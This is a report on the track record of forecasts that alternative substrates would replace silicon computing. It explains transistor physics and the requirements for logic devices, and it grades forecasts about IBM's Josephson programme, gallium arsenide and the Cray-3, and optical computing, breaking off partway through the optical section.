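# Track record of forecasts that alternative substrates would replace silicon computing

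## What it means to replace silicon, and how the forecasts are scored

Nearly all computer processors and working memory are silicon chips. Since the 1960s, engineers, companies and journalists have forecast that another substrate (the physical medium in which a computer stores and switches signals) would replace silicon. Candidates have included superconductors, which carry current without resistance when cold enough, light, DNA, single molecules, and memristors, which are resistors that keep their last setting when the power goes off. None had displaced silicon from mainstream computing by late 2026, though some found smaller uses.

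In *The Diverse Ecology of Electronic Materials*, Mody describes two groups of challengers to silicon. Some were silicon experts dissatisfied with its performance, and others were experts in other materials who wanted to enter the mainstream. Both had to compare their alternatives with the same device.

### How a silicon transistor switches

A chip is a very large collection of switches. Since about 1990, nearly all of them have been CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) switches, which are built from field-effect transistors. In each transistor, two patches of silicon, the source and the drain, contain impurities that let them conduct, while the silicon between them normally blocks current. A thin insulator covers this middle region, and an electrode called the gate sits on top of the insulator. In one type of transistor, a positive voltage on the gate draws electrons into the silicon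 below, where they form a conducting channel from source to drain. The channel disappears when the voltage is removed. A second type conducts when the gate voltage is low.

CMOS puts one transistor of each type in series between the power supply and ground and feeds the same input to both gates. In the simplest circuit, the inverter, the output is taken from the point between the two transistors. A high input connects that point to ground and cuts it off from the supply, so the output drops to zero. A low input does the opposite. One of the two transistors is always off, so the circuit draws power only while it switches. For this reason, CMOS gradually replaced the older bipolar transistor in fast machines, according to *On Some Modern Uses of the Electron in Logic and Memory*, a 1997 survey by Fowler, a retired IBM physicist.

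The transistor's great strength is gain, which means that a small signal controls a much larger one. In *The Future of Solid-State Electronics*, Keyes (1992) put the gain at 100 or 1,000 times, because a charge held on the gate lets other charge flow past indefinitely. The vacuum tube worked on the same principle.

Silicon itself is a middling material. Electrons move about half as fast in it as in germanium, which was used in the first transistors. Fowler credited silicon's success to its oxide, which is a stable and nearly perfect insulator, keeps out impurities, and etches so easily that it can serve as a stencil for the next manufacturing step.

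### Shrinking, and the moving target

In *Can We Switch by Control of Quantum Mechanical Transmission?* (1989), Landauer called the recipe for better computer devices "very simple": make them smaller. Electrons then travel less far and there is less capacitance to charge at each switching, so every operation takes less time and energy. Each transistor also costs less, because processing a wafer costs about the same however many it holds. Keyes noted that by 1992 a wafer could hold well over a billion. Fowler reported that the smallest feature on a chip had halved about every five years since 1970, when it measured about 10 micrometres. At that rate it would measure about 0.24 micrometres after 27 years, close to the 0.25-micrometre features that factories were producing in 1997.

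According to the formulas in the National Academies' *Computers of the Future*, shrinking every dimension by a factor of S while keeping the voltage constant cuts delay by a factor of S² and the energy of each switching by a factor of S. The number of devices per unit area rises by a factor of S², and heat per unit area rises by a factor of S³. With S = 2, the chip is four times as fast and four times as dense, but it produces eight times as much heat per unit area. Lowering the voltage in proportion to the dimensions avoids the extra heat, and in practice designers compromised between the two schemes.

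Voltage cannot fall indefinitely, though. Electrons at room temperature have a spread of energies equivalent to about 0.026 volts, and a switch has to raise and lower its barrier by many times that to turn fully on and off. Mathuriya, Kotlyar and colleagues (*Solid-state transcapacitor*, 2026) still count this limit among the main obstacles to reducing the energy CMOS uses, and they expect density to keep improving while voltage barely changes.

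Heat also explains why a faster switch doesn't necessarily make a faster computer. Transistors can already switch in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Large chips run far slower, partly because long wires are hard to drive that fast, but mainly because, according to Stanford University's *Optical logic?*, the chip would melt. A rival substrate that switches faster but uses more energy per switch would overheat at a lower clock speed. Many forecasts of the kind "a thousand times faster than silicon" are based on the speed of a single switch and don't account for heat.

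The other difficulty for a rival is that silicon keeps improving. Each halving of feature size fit three to four times as many devices into the same area. If a rival took ten years to get from a device demonstration (a laboratory result showing that one switch, or a few, works) to a product, silicon would have gone through two halvings by then, making it nine to sixteen times denser than the silicon the rival's inventors had compared it with. For example, Alan Huang of Bell Labs told the Associated Press in 1990 that by the end of the decade supercomputers could contain more photonic components than electronic ones, and might run at least 100 times faster than the machines of the day. Clock rates had risen nearly a hundredfold by 2000, as Communications of the ACM noted when it looked back at the quotation, but optical transistors had contributed nothing to the increase.

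Predictions that silicon would run out of room have also been unreliable. Fowler recalled that in the early 1970s engineers thought it unlikely that optical projection, the method of printing patterns on chips, could go below 1,000 nanometres. By 1997 it was using light with a wavelength of 248 nanometres. *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics* (Friedman and Hanbicki, 2021) describes the same pattern in Moore's law, the exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Engineers reluctantly agree that this growth will end, but new materials and designs keep delaying it.

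So a rival has to be compared with silicon as it stands on the day the rival goes on sale. Fowler's test for a successor was that it be as good as silicon in most respects and distinctly better in at least one. It must also justify abandoning an enormous investment. A fab, the factory that patterns silicon wafers into chips, already cost more than $2 billion in 1997.

### What a logic device needs

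A physicist can show that a new switch works by picking a few good specimens and tuning each one by hand. A computer contains millions of switches that nobody can tune individually, and each takes its input from another that is just as imperfect. In *Molecular Electronics*, a 2005 review of computing with molecules, Xue and Ratner blame this difference for the failure of many ingenious schemes.

The first problem is signal loss. According to Keyes, a machine may handle a piece of information hundreds or even thousands of times. Suppose a 1 starts out as 1 volt and each stage passes on 99% of what it receives. After n stages the signal is 0.99ⁿ volts. After 69 stages it is below half a volt, and a receiver that separates 0 from 1 at the midpoint reads it as a 0. If each stage instead checks only whether its input is above half a volt and, if so, connects its output to a fresh 1-volt supply,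 the loss does not accumulate.

| Stages passed | Signal without restoration (volts) | Signal with restoration (volts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.99 |

This is signal restoration, which pushes a signal back to a clean 0 or 1 at each stage. Ordinary amplification can't replace it because small errors in the gain compound. An amplifier that exactly made up the 1% loss would hold the level steady, but one that overshot by 0.1% would make the signal grow 2.7 times over a thousand stages, and the noise would grow with it. Landauer pointed out that restoration must release heat, because forcing many slightly different inputs to one standard output throws information away. He therefore thought a computer that dissipated no energy would be undesirable even if someone could build it, since without restoration it would work only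 with perfect parts.

Restoration depends on gain. In a simple model, the output rises in a straight line with slope G, the gain, around a midpoint of 0.5 volts and stays flat at 0 or 1 volt elsewhere. The stage can then tolerate an input error of up to 0.5 × (1 − 1/G) volts and still deliver a perfect output. This margin is 0.45 volts with a gain of 10, 0.25 volts with a gain of 2, and under 0.05 volts with a gain of 1.1. If a manufacturing flaw raises a device's midpoint by 0.1 volts, a device with a gain of 10 still has a margin of 0.35 volts, but one with a gain of 1.1 no longer outputs a full 1 volt even when it receives 1 volt.

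Circuits tolerate variation between components largely because of gain, and the tunnel diode failed for lack of it. A tunnel diode has two stable states, and a small extra current can switch it from one to the other only if the circuit is already very close to the switching point. Keyes observed that this is easy to arrange on a laboratory bench but much harder for 100,000 or a million mass-produced devices at once. *Component variability as a limit in digital electronics* (2008) applies the same explanation to superconducting switches and resonant tunnelling devices, both of which had attracted massive investment. Landauer contrasted such devices with a tap or a wall switch, which needs no calibration because a hard enough push opens or closes it fully.

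Each output must also drive several inputs, which engineers call fan-out. *Are optical transistors the logical next step?* (Miller, 2010) sets the minimum at two. The output must be the same kind of signal as the input, because a light-driven switch that takes in one wavelength and emits another cannot drive an identical switch. The input must also be isolated from the output so that reflected signals do not act as new inputs. Most optical effects lack this isolation, which transistors provide. Miller reviewed the proposals for optical logic and found that nearly all failed most of his criteria. Only one device had ever met them well enough for anyone to build large systems from it.

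Yield, the share of finished chips that work, also matters, and a device demonstration gives no evidence about it. Fowler's 1997 example was an IBM processor with about eight million transistors. If one transistor in a million were faulty, the faults fell at random, and any single fault ruined the chip, about one chip in 3,000 would work. For nine chips out of ten to work, the fault rate would have to be about one in 76 million.

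Nikonov and Young (2013), two researchers at Intel, list most of these conditions in *Overview of Beyond-CMOS Devices and A Uniform Methodology for Their Benchmarking*. They first require a non-linear response, gain above one, an output that can drive the next device, no feedback and a complete set of logic operations. Size, speed and energy come next, followed by practical matters such as working at room temperature and being manufacturable on the same wafer as CMOS. The energy target alone is severe. Miller expected future transistors to switch on tens of attojoules (an attojoule is a billionth of a billionth of a joule), which is the energy of a few hundred photons.

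By the usual count, three technologies have passed. Xue and Ratner, drawing on earlier work by Keyes, say that only the relay, the vacuum tube and the transistor have combined isolation, fan-out and high gain. The count holds for machines that sold widely, but Landauer mentions one exception among working computers, a 1950s scheme that stored bits in electrical oscillations and was used in Japan.

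People with opposite interests agree on this list of requirements, which is a good reason to trust it. Keyes, Landauer and Fowler all worked at the same IBM laboratory, and Fowler admitted to having benefited from the silicon revolution. But Miller invented optical logic devices himself, and Mathuriya and colleagues work for Kepler Computing, which has its own candidate to succeed the transistor. They hold that candidate to five requirements, including inversion and gain. The list applies to digital logic with long chains of stages. Memory has easier requirements, and a communications link needs far fewer devices than a general-purpose computer, so a substrate can fail as logic and still be useful.

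### The scoring rules

Each case history ends with a table of forecasts. Each row gives the speaker, the date, the claim, the horizon (the time by which the claim should come true) and any hedges. Only a dated forecast, meaning one that names both an outcome and a time, can come true on time.

The claims fall into four kinds. In a replacement forecast, a new substrate takes over most of a use that silicon now serves. A product forecast requires only that something be on sale by a certain date. In a niche forecast, the substrate sells or works in a limited use while silicon keeps the main market. In a sceptical forecast, a rival fails or silicon keeps its position. Mody gives a good reason for separating these kinds, which is that even successful new technologies have not completely replaced the old ones, contrary to the familiar story. Vacuum tubes survive in expensive audio equipment. Gallium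 arsenide and its relatives, long promoted as better than silicon, came to be used in lasers and light-emitting diodes, so anyone who forecast only that use was right.

| Grade | What earns it |
|---|---|
| True on time | The outcome came about within the stated period |
| True late | It came about after the period ended, but by late 2026 |
| True only in a niche | The forecast promised replacement or general use, and the substrate reached only a limited one |
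| False | The period ended and neither the outcome nor a niche version of it has come about |
| Too vague to score | The forecast names no outcome that an outsider could check, or no time |

When a forecast gives a range of dates, the later one counts, so the horizon of "ten to fifteen years" that Xue and Ratner gave in 2005 for practical molecular electronics runs to 2020. Use in a niche counts only if the substrate does the job the forecast was about, so optical cables do not make a forecast of optical logic partly true. A product counts when outside customers can buy it. Forecasts whose horizon is still in the future get no grade. Mathuriya and colleagues write that their device offers "a pathway" to energy use 100 times lower, but they give no date, and the claim is too vague to score however good the device turns out to be. Sceptical forecasts without a date can be scored, because a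 claim that something will never happen can be proved false at any time, and they count as true until then.

The "true late" grade exists because rejected devices can succeed later. Thin-film transistors attracted much attention in the 1960s and again in the 1970s, but they became important only once there were flat liquid-crystal screens for them to control.

Huang said "could" and "may", as nearly everyone does. Excusing forecasts for those words would leave almost nothing to grade, so Huang's counts as a forecast of replacement in supercomputers by 2000, and it was false. The hundredfold gain in speed earns no credit because it came from silicon. But a speaker who says "may" and means a one-in-five chance isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen. A "false" is therefore weaker evidence of bad judgement when the forecast was heavily hedged than when it was a flat promise, and the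 table includes the hedge so that readers can allow for it.

This report attributes headlines and journalists' paraphrases to the outlet, and attributes to researchers only their own published or directly quoted words, because the two can differ a great deal. For example, Scientific American's *Optical Circuits* describes an optical transistor that meets Miller's fan-out criterion. The transistor's inventor, Minghao Qi of Purdue University, did not expect it to challenge the electronic transistor, because it consumes a lot more power. Treating news of an optical transistor as a forecast of optical computers would attribute to Qi a claim he had declined to make.

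Even with that precaution, the sample is biased toward optimistic forecasts. Landauer observed that people who need funding write the papers and organise the workshops, while sceptics have little reason to speak up and nobody writes a paper to announce that a technology has been abandoned. Engineers who kept their doubts to themselves left no dated statements to quote. The share of recorded forecasts that failed will therefore overstate how often the field as a whole was wrong.

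## Superconducting and gallium arsenide logic, 1967 to the 1990s

From 1967 to 1983, IBM tried to build a computer from superconducting switches. According to Mody, the programme grew larger and got further than the company's other attempts to find an alternative to silicon. It also left unusually good evidence, because IBM twice asked its own staff to forecast how superconducting chips would compare with silicon.

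### The Josephson junction

A Josephson junction consists of two superconductors separated by an insulator so thin that electrons can tunnel through it. Brian Josephson predicted in 1962 that pairs of electrons would cross the insulator without resistance. As long as the current stays below a critical value, there is no voltage across the junction, which represents a 0. If the current exceeds that value, or the magnetic field of a nearby wire lowers the critical value below the current, the junction becomes resistive and a voltage of about 3 millivolts appears, which represents a 1. The junction then latches, meaning that it stays resistive until its supply current stops.

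The shortest possible switching time of a Josephson junction is the flux quantum (the smallest unit of magnetic flux that a superconducting loop can hold) divided by the voltage. The flux quantum is 2.07 millivolt-picoseconds, so at about 3 millivolts the limit is about 0.7 picoseconds. Real junctions are slower because they have capacitance to charge. Even so, *Josephson computer technology* (Hayakawa, 1986) reported gates that switched in under 10 picoseconds and used a few microwatts, about a thousandth of the power of a semiconductor device.

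The low power of superconducting circuits mattered as much as their speed. Hayakawa, who led the Japanese government laboratory's work on superconducting computers, noted that wiring delays took up more than 40% of a conventional computer's cycle time. Packing circuits closer together would shorten those delays, but only if the circuits gave off little heat. Liquid helium removes just 0.6 watts per square centimetre, so a chip 5 millimetres square can shed 0.15 watts, which is still enough for 50,000 devices using 3 microwatts each.

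### Keyes's warnings about silicon

IBM's second motive was the fear that silicon would soon overheat. Keyes set out the argument in IEEE Spectrum (1969). Transistor circuits had become about a thousand times faster, but the fastest still used roughly 0.1 watts each. A boiling liquid carries away at most about 100 watts per square centimetre, so no more than 1,000 circuits could share a square centimetre, and they would sit about 0.03 centimetres apart. A signal crosses that distance in 3 picoseconds. A typical connection in a computer spans at least ten such distances, so a signal takes at least 30 picoseconds to cross it. A separate calculation of the heat building up inside each transistor gave a limit of 20 picoseconds.

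Keyes concluded that speed could rise only about tenfold before further progress required "radical deviations from the current lines of development". The most straightforward was cooling. By his formula, the power a circuit needs is proportional to the square of the temperature, so it is some 5,000 times lower at the temperature of liquid helium than at room temperature. Helium removes heat about 100 times less well than a room-temperature fluid, but circuits could still be packed about fifty times more densely. Semiconductors work badly at such temperatures, so Keyes pointed to superconductivity instead. In 1975 he called Josephson devices "the most likely candidate" for a much larger and faster computer, in a passage that Mody quotes.

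He was right about the bipolar circuits of the day but wrong about silicon in general. His calculation assumed 0.1 watts per circuit, and at that rate a chip with a million circuits would need 100 kilowatts. That assumption didn't hold for CMOS, which draws power mainly when it switches. By the 90-nanometre generation of the mid-2000s, silicon gates had delays of around 13 picoseconds at room temperature, according to a comparison in *Superconductivity at IBM* (Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen, 2012). Hardly anyone followed the advice to cool transistors. According to *The challenge of operating computers at ultra low temperatures* (Electronics Cooling, 2001), only one commercial computer, the ETA10 of the late 1980s, had ever run below −40°C.

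### IBM's programme, 1967 to 1980

IBM had already abandoned one superconducting switch, the cryotron, in 1965. In a cryotron, the magnetic field of one wire destroyed the superconductivity of another. About 100 people were working on the device by the end of 1956, but some cryotrons proved up to 100 times slower than expected, and too few circuits worked.

Juri Matisoo, a magnetics researcher at IBM, made Josephson junctions using mothballed equipment from the cryotron project (Mody 2016, *Between research and development*). In 1966 he published a measurement of a junction switching in under a nanosecond, and in 1967 he had a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. His manager, Wilhelm Anacker, thought the results showed that Josephson logic could compete with the silicon chips then forecast, and started a small research programme that year.

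The National Security Agency (NSA) agreed in late 1972 to pay about a quarter of the costs of IBM's programme, hoping for a machine fast enough to break Soviet codes. The programme peaked in the early 1980s at around 125 people and $20 million a year. AT&T and Sperry each ran a project about a tenth of that size in case IBM succeeded.

Expectations grew with the budget. In June 1978 Physics Today reported that Matisoo hoped for a machine with a cycle time of a few nanoseconds, compared with 58 for IBM's fastest computer on the market, and system performance 10 to 50 times better. Anacker told the magazine it was not clear that IBM would ever manufacture one. Journalists were less careful. Elektor's *The Josephson computer* (1980) called the machine the "super brain" of the near future and said it would be 20 times faster. Scientific American described the technology in Matisoo's article *The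 Superconducting Computer* (1980) as one that "would replace transistors". In October 1982 National Geographic described a refrigerated supercomputer the size of a grapefruit and reported that IBM hoped to build a prototype "in a few years". IBM's Lewis Branscomb replied "I'll tell you in the 1990s" when asked whether it would matter commercially.

### The two internal comparisons

By 1980 IBM's Josephson programme cost enough that senior managers wanted a direct comparison with silicon. Emerson Pugh, a physicist with experience in product development, assembled specialists in both technologies. They had to predict how far silicon bipolar chips would improve over the next 15 years, and whether Josephson chips could overtake them.

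Pugh's team estimated that, with another decade of development, a Josephson chip could be three to six times as fast as a bipolar chip giving off the same heat. This was well short of the 10 to 50 times that Matisoo had hoped for two years earlier, but he was comparing a whole computer with a machine already on sale, whereas Pugh's team was comparing two future technologies. The team also warned that gates sometimes failed to reset between cycles, and it found that silicon engineers had been far more successful than anyone had hoped at shrinking their circuits without overheating them.

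Mody found that people inside IBM drew opposite conclusions from the study. The programme's leaders and the NSA thought it gave them no reason to stop. Robert Gunther-Mohr, a physicist at IBM, wrote to the director of research, Ralph Gomory, that given the technical uncertainties, an advantage of "at most 3" did not justify continuing without significant changes. A task force met at the end of 1980, and 12 of its 15 members voted to cancel the programme.

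Joseph Logue was one of the three who did not. He had helped IBM adopt transistors and then integrated circuits, and he argued that bad management made it impossible to tell whether the technology was at fault. Gomory put him in charge for two years. Most of the veterans Mody interviewed reject Logue's criticism but admit that basic choices, such as whether to use lead or niobium, remained undecided for a long time.

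Logue's team worked on two obstacles, manufacturing and the design of a fast cache (the small memory that feeds the processor). A development line at East Fishkill, New York, had met most of its consistency targets by mid-1983. Gallagher and colleagues, two of whom worked on the programme, take this as proof that critics of the manufacturing were wrong. But the line was making test chips, and it never had to produce working caches in quantity because nobody had designed a reliable one.

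In 1983 Pugh ran a second study, which added gallium arsenide to the comparison. Josephson chips now looked less likely to work and less competitive if they did. Gallagher and colleagues write that by then, even if the memory problem had been solved, the advantage over silicon would have been only "a factor of three or so" at introduction and would probably have shrunk afterwards. IBM cancelled the programme on 23 September 1983. Mody estimates that it cost about $250 million in total, in mid-2010s dollars.

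Both studies, including the one whose forecast ended the programme, used bipolar silicon as the benchmark, but CMOS later displaced it.

### Why the advantage shrank

IBM's best test circuits passed a signal from gate to gate in 13 picoseconds. Its most complex demonstration, a three-chip model of the critical path through the planned computer, had a cycle time of 3,700 picoseconds. The path contained about ten levels of logic. At 13 picoseconds each, they would have taken 130 picoseconds, less than 4% of the cycle. Wiring, connections between chips, slower practical gates, the reset and the cache also took time. The engineers had to substitute a wire with a one-nanosecond delay for the cache.

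Resetting the gates was a problem that silicon didn't have. Because the gates latched, the designers powered them with an alternating current that passed through zero at the end of every cycle and switched them all off. If the current passed through zero too quickly, a gate could go straight into the opposite voltage state without resetting, a fault known as punchthrough. Hayakawa estimated that the reset had to take more than 600 picoseconds to make this acceptably rare. If a 2-nanosecond cycle contains 1.4 nanoseconds of logic and 0.6 of reset, doubling the speed of the logic cuts the cycle to 1.3 nanoseconds, which makes the computer about 1.5 times as fast instead of twice as fast. IBM's engineers doubted that a practical cycle could go below about 1 nanosecond.

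Shrinking the devices didn't help much either. Thermal motion can switch a junction by accident, so the critical current had to stay above about 100 microamps to keep such errors rare in a large machine. Because the superconductor also fixes the voltage, a smaller device uses as much power as a larger one. Halving every dimension would therefore quadruple both the number of devices and the heat in a given area. Bipolar silicon later ran into a similar limit.

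Memory was worse because its cells were hard to shrink. Each cell stored a bit as a single flux quantum in a superconducting loop, and the flux quantum has a fixed value. Flux is inductance multiplied by current, so a cell that uses less current needs more inductance, which takes up space. A few years after the cancellation, IBM had a silicon cache chip that held about 5,000 bits and responded in under a nanosecond at room temperature, exceeding the Josephson team's target of about 4,000 bits in 1 nanosecond.

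The programme also depended on the silicon industry it was meant to replace. Matisoo wrote in 1980 that making the junctions relied "almost entirely on methods learned in the development of semiconductor devices". The team built its chips on silicon wafers, patterned them by photolithography, and needed IBM's silicon manufacturing experts as production approached. This dependence would have made it hard for Josephson chips to get ahead in miniaturisation, because any better patterning method was just as useful for silicon chips.

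The veterans Mody spoke to all came to accept the cancellation, but they still disagree about which of these problems justified it. Keyes thought no one could have known about these problems in 1967. He wrote in 1985 that limits of this kind "must be discovered by expensive experience".

### Gallium arsenide

Gallium arsenide was a less drastic change than superconducting logic, since it is a semiconductor and its devices are transistors. Its attraction was its higher electron mobility, the speed electrons reach in a given electric field. Sachs (2008), in *Major Technology Misses of the 80's and 90's*, puts it at three times that of silicon, while Time's *Fast and Smart* reported that electrons moved "up to ten times as fast". Sachs recalls that companies turned to gallium arsenide and fast bipolar chips partly because they feared CMOS features could not shrink below the wavelength of visible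 light.

The most prominent convert to gallium arsenide was Seymour Cray, the leading designer of supercomputers, who chose it for all the logic of his Cray-3. In a lecture in late 1988, he said he hoped to deliver the machine before the end of 1989, according to an online summary, *Seymour Cray talk from about the time of the Cray 3*. Time also gave 1989 as the date. In November 1989, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Silicon's Speedier Cousins* gave a later date of mid-1991 and expected the Cray-3 to be the most powerful supercomputer in the world. It also described a plan by DARPA, the US military research agency, to replace silicon parts with gallium arsenide ones in eleven weapon systems. The computer designer Gene Amdahl was among the doubters, and Tech Monitor reported that he told a supercomputing conference gallium arsenide might not have every advantage.

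In December 1991 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory cancelled its $30 million order for the first Cray-3 after Cray's company missed a deadline for tests. The laboratory bought a machine from Cray's former company instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lab Cancels Supercomputer in Blow to Cray*. The only Cray-3 to reach an outside user went on loan to the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado in October 1993. NCAR's *CCC Cray-3* records that the company built four prototypes and was still building four more that it hoped to market. The machine worked but found no buyers, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported when the company filed for bankruptcy that March. A second company, Prisma, planned a gallium arsenide supercomputer with 49 chips running at 250 megahertz but never finished it.

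Sachs blames power consumption and immature manufacturing, but above all the steady improvement of CMOS. Gallium arsenide had no practical complementary transistor, so its circuits could not save power the way CMOS does. Its higher electron mobility also helps less than it seems to, because in the strong electric fields of small transistors, electrons approach a maximum speed whatever their mobility. The National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics* calculated that at the limits of the two materials, silicon needs about 20% more switching energy and 33% more transit time than gallium arsenide, and called both differences insignificant.

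Keyes had said much the same in 1969. His speed limits did not depend on mobility, and he expected new semiconductors to bring "only limited progress" in logic because there were few candidates and evaluating even one would cost an enormous amount. Gallium arsenide found its market outside computing, so its success there does not count towards the forecasts of gallium arsenide computers. By 2008 the surviving manufacturers on Sachs's list were making communications chips, and the material is common in mobile phone radio amplifiers, lasers and light-emitting diodes.

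### Superconducting logic after IBM

Japan's government funded its own Josephson programme from 1981 to 1989, continuing after IBM stopped. Hayakawa explained in 1986 that the Japanese laboratories still believed the devices outperformed semiconductors. To address some of IBM's difficulties, the laboratories replaced the soft lead alloys, which could change during storage at room temperature, with niobium compounds. They also used a power supply with two overlapping currents, which gave the gates longer to reset without slowing the calculation.

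Fujitsu demonstrated a 4-bit microprocessor running at 1.1 gigahertz in 1988. Tech Monitor called it 25 times faster than its silicon counterparts and wrote that the Japanese "look set to have the last laugh". The Japanese government's Electrotechnical Laboratory later built a complete four-chip computer, which it said could execute a billion instructions a second, according to Tech Monitor. But the computer contained only 26,000 junctions, at about the time silicon microprocessors passed a million transistors. According to Mody, the Japanese programme concluded, as IBM's had, that silicon had improved too fast to catch up with.

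A separate Japanese project developed a superconducting device called the quantum flux parametron between 1986 and 1991, according to JPRS (1992), a US government translation service. MANA, a Japanese processor from around 2020, is based on a low-energy version of that device. It has just over 20,000 junctions, according to the encyclopedia article *Superconducting computing*. The size of these demonstration machines had therefore hardly changed in thirty years.

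Newer superconducting circuits represent a bit as a brief pulse carrying one flux quantum. They don't latch, so punchthrough no longer limits their speed, and researchers have run small ones at hundreds of gigahertz. Fast memory was still unsolved when Gallagher and colleagues wrote in 2012.

Cooling still offsets much of any power saving. R&D World reports that the best commercial coolers need 200 to 300 watts to remove one watt of heat at 4 degrees above absolute zero. The thousandfold advantage that Hayakawa described would therefore shrink to between three and five times. R&D World nevertheless claims that a superconducting computer would be 100 times as efficient as a silicon one after cooling, which would require circuits that use 20,000 to 30,000 times less power. That may be achievable for logic alone, but nobody has demonstrated it in a full-sized computer with memory.

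As of late 2026, superconducting logic is still limited to demonstrations and prototypes. *Commercial Applications*, a page by the superconductor industry's own coalition, CCAS, describes superconducting computing as a solution that "requires development". Josephson junctions are sold in sensitive magnetic detectors and used in many quantum computers, but neither runs ordinary programs faster than silicon, which was the goal of IBM's machine.

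### Scores

The 1980 study estimated what ten more years of work could achieve, but IBM stopped after three, so the estimate was never fairly tested. The Cray-3 reached one user in 1993, but that machine was a prototype on loan, and the ones intended for sale were never finished, so only a generous grader might call Cray's forecast "true late".

| Speaker and date | Claim | Horizon | Hedge | Grade |
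|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyes, IEEE Spectrum, 1969 | Transistor logic can gain about tenfold in speed, then needs "radical deviations" | None | Called the extrapolation rash | Too vague to score: CMOS might count as a radical deviation |
| Keyes, IEEE Spectrum, 1969 | New semiconductors will bring "only limited progress" in logic | None | "Promises" | True so far |
| Keyes, 1975 | Josephson devices are the likeliest route to a much larger, faster computer | None | "Appear to be" | Too vague to score |
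| Matisoo, in Physics Today, 1978 | System performance 10 to 50 times better | None | "If things go well" | Too vague to score |
| Scientific American, 1980 | Superconducting switches replace transistors; a billion operations a second | None | "Would", "might" | Too vague to score, though a Japanese prototype reportedly reached the speed |
| Elektor, 1980 | A Josephson computer 20 times faster | "Near future" | None | False: 46 years is not the near future |
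| IBM's first study, 1980 | Josephson chips three to six times as fast as bipolar silicon | 1990 | "Could", given ten more years of work | Not graded: IBM stopped in 1983 |
| National Geographic, 1982 | IBM builds a prototype computer | "A few years" | "Hopes" | False |
| IBM's second study, 1983 | Neither Josephson nor gallium arsenide chips will beat silicon by enough to justify the cost | Foreseeable future | "Most likely" | True so far |
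| Cray, late 1988 | Cray-3 delivered | End of 1989 | "Hoped" | False |
| Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1989 | Cray-3 deliveries begin; the world's most powerful supercomputer | Mid-1991 | "Expected", "scheduled" | False |
| Tech Monitor, late 1980s | Japan has "the last laugh" with Josephson chips | None | "Look set to" | Too vague to score |

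## Optical computers: the forecasts of the 1980s

An optical computer would carry and switch its signals as beams of light instead of electric currents. Time's *Harnessing The Speed of Light* (early 1990) traced the first attempts to the late 1950s, when researchers tried mercury-arc lamps and even sunlight. After the laser was invented, IBM spent four years and $100 million on switches operated by laser beams. It then largely gave up because the switches used too much energy and often overheated.

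Interest returned in the 1980s with better materials and military money. One sponsor was the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. Garfinkel reported in *Optical computers at speed of light* (1986) that many experts thought any such system would have to rely on optical computing. The Pentagon's Advisory Group on Electron Devices estimated in its 1991 *Extended Special Technology Area Review on High-Speed Optical Processing* that by 1990 the US government was spending about $45 million a year on optical processing, and American industry about $75 million.

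### What light offers

Light beams pass through each other unchanged, whereas electrical signals in neighbouring wires interfere with one another, so light can carry many signals side by side without a separate insulated path for each. The National Academies' *Opportunities in Information Processing*, from the late 1980s, noted that one lens can project an array of light sources onto a matching array of detectors. With sources 10 micrometres apart, an array 1 centimetre square holds a million channels. The Advisory Group on Electron Devices put the practical limit for electrical connections at about 1,000 per chip.

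When light from a picture passes through a lens, it forms the picture's Fourier transform, which sorts the image into coarse and fine patterns. An electronic computer needs a long calculation to do the same. The US military was already using this effect to process radar images, but such machines were analogue and each did one job. The forecasts of the 1980s were about general-purpose digital computers, which have to perform logic operations.

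### The energy objection

Logic requires one signal to change what happens to another, but crossing light beams don't affect each other. Suppose two beams, each with a brightness of 0 or 1, fall on the same spot. The total brightness is 0, 1 or 2, and an AND gate has to respond to 2 but not to 1. This requires a material whose transparency or refractive index changes with brightness, and in most materials the change is tiny unless the light is very intense.

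Electrons interact far more readily than photons. Landauer (1970), in *The Future Evolution of the Computer*, called the electron's charge a convenient "handle" and explained that uncharged signals generally need very high energies to affect one another. In 1969, Keyes and his colleague J. A. Armstrong had found that all the existing proposals for optical logic needed high energies. Landauer added that their analysis didn't rule out low-energy schemes nobody had thought of yet. Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, also took the objection seriously. Its paper *On The Physical Limits of Digital Optical Switching and Logic Elements* (1982) cited Keyes's finding that heat severely limits optical logic.

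Some devices can switch a beam with very little light, but they usually have some other drawback. Communications of the ACM describes an optical transistor, built by Vladan Vuletić's group at MIT, in which a single photon turns a beam on or off. It uses about 20,000 caesium atoms, cooled to a few millionths of a degree above absolute zero, between mirrors that bounce the light back and forth hundreds of thousands of times. The repeated passes make up for the weakness of the interaction, but they take time. If the mirrors were 1 centimetre apart, 200,000 crossings would take almost 7 microseconds, during which a 100-megahertz silicon chip completes nearly 700 cycles.

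### Light and the speed of wires

Popular accounts gave a simpler reason for wanting optical computers: light is faster than electricity. Time wrote that photons can travel about ten times as fast as electrons. The comparison is irrelevant because electrons don't have to travel the length of a wire to deliver a signal. When a circuit changes the voltage at one end of a wire, an electromagnetic wave carries the change to the other, at roughly half the speed of light on a typical circuit board. A signal crosses 30 centimetres in about 1 nanosecond through air, 1.5 nanoseconds through glass fibre and 2 nanoseconds along a copper track.

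In his 1970 article, Landauer divided the delay at each logic stage of a large, fast machine into three roughly equal parts: the switch, the charging of extra capacitance because the signal goes to several places, and the signal's journey through the machine. By that estimate, doubling the signal's speed would halve only the last part, cutting the total delay by about a sixth and making the computer about 1.2 times as fast.

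Wires slow computers down mainly because each one has to be charged before the far end registers a new signal. Light avoids that delay, which gives it an advantage in carrying signals over a distance, but faster transmission doesn't make the switch at the far end work any faster.

### Miller's switch

David Miller of Bell Labs avoided much of the energy problem by letting light act on electrons inside the switch. His self-electro-optic effect device, or SEED, is a stack of very thin layers of gallium arsenide and aluminium gallium arsenide. A voltage across the stack changes how much light it absorbs, and the absorbed light produces a current that changes the voltage. This feedback gives the device two stable states, one more transparent than the other, and a short, bright pulse flips it between them. The Bell Labs paper *Optical logic and the self electro-optic effect device (SEED)* (1984)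 presented it as a remedy for the heat produced by earlier optical gates, although Time dated the breakthrough to 1986.

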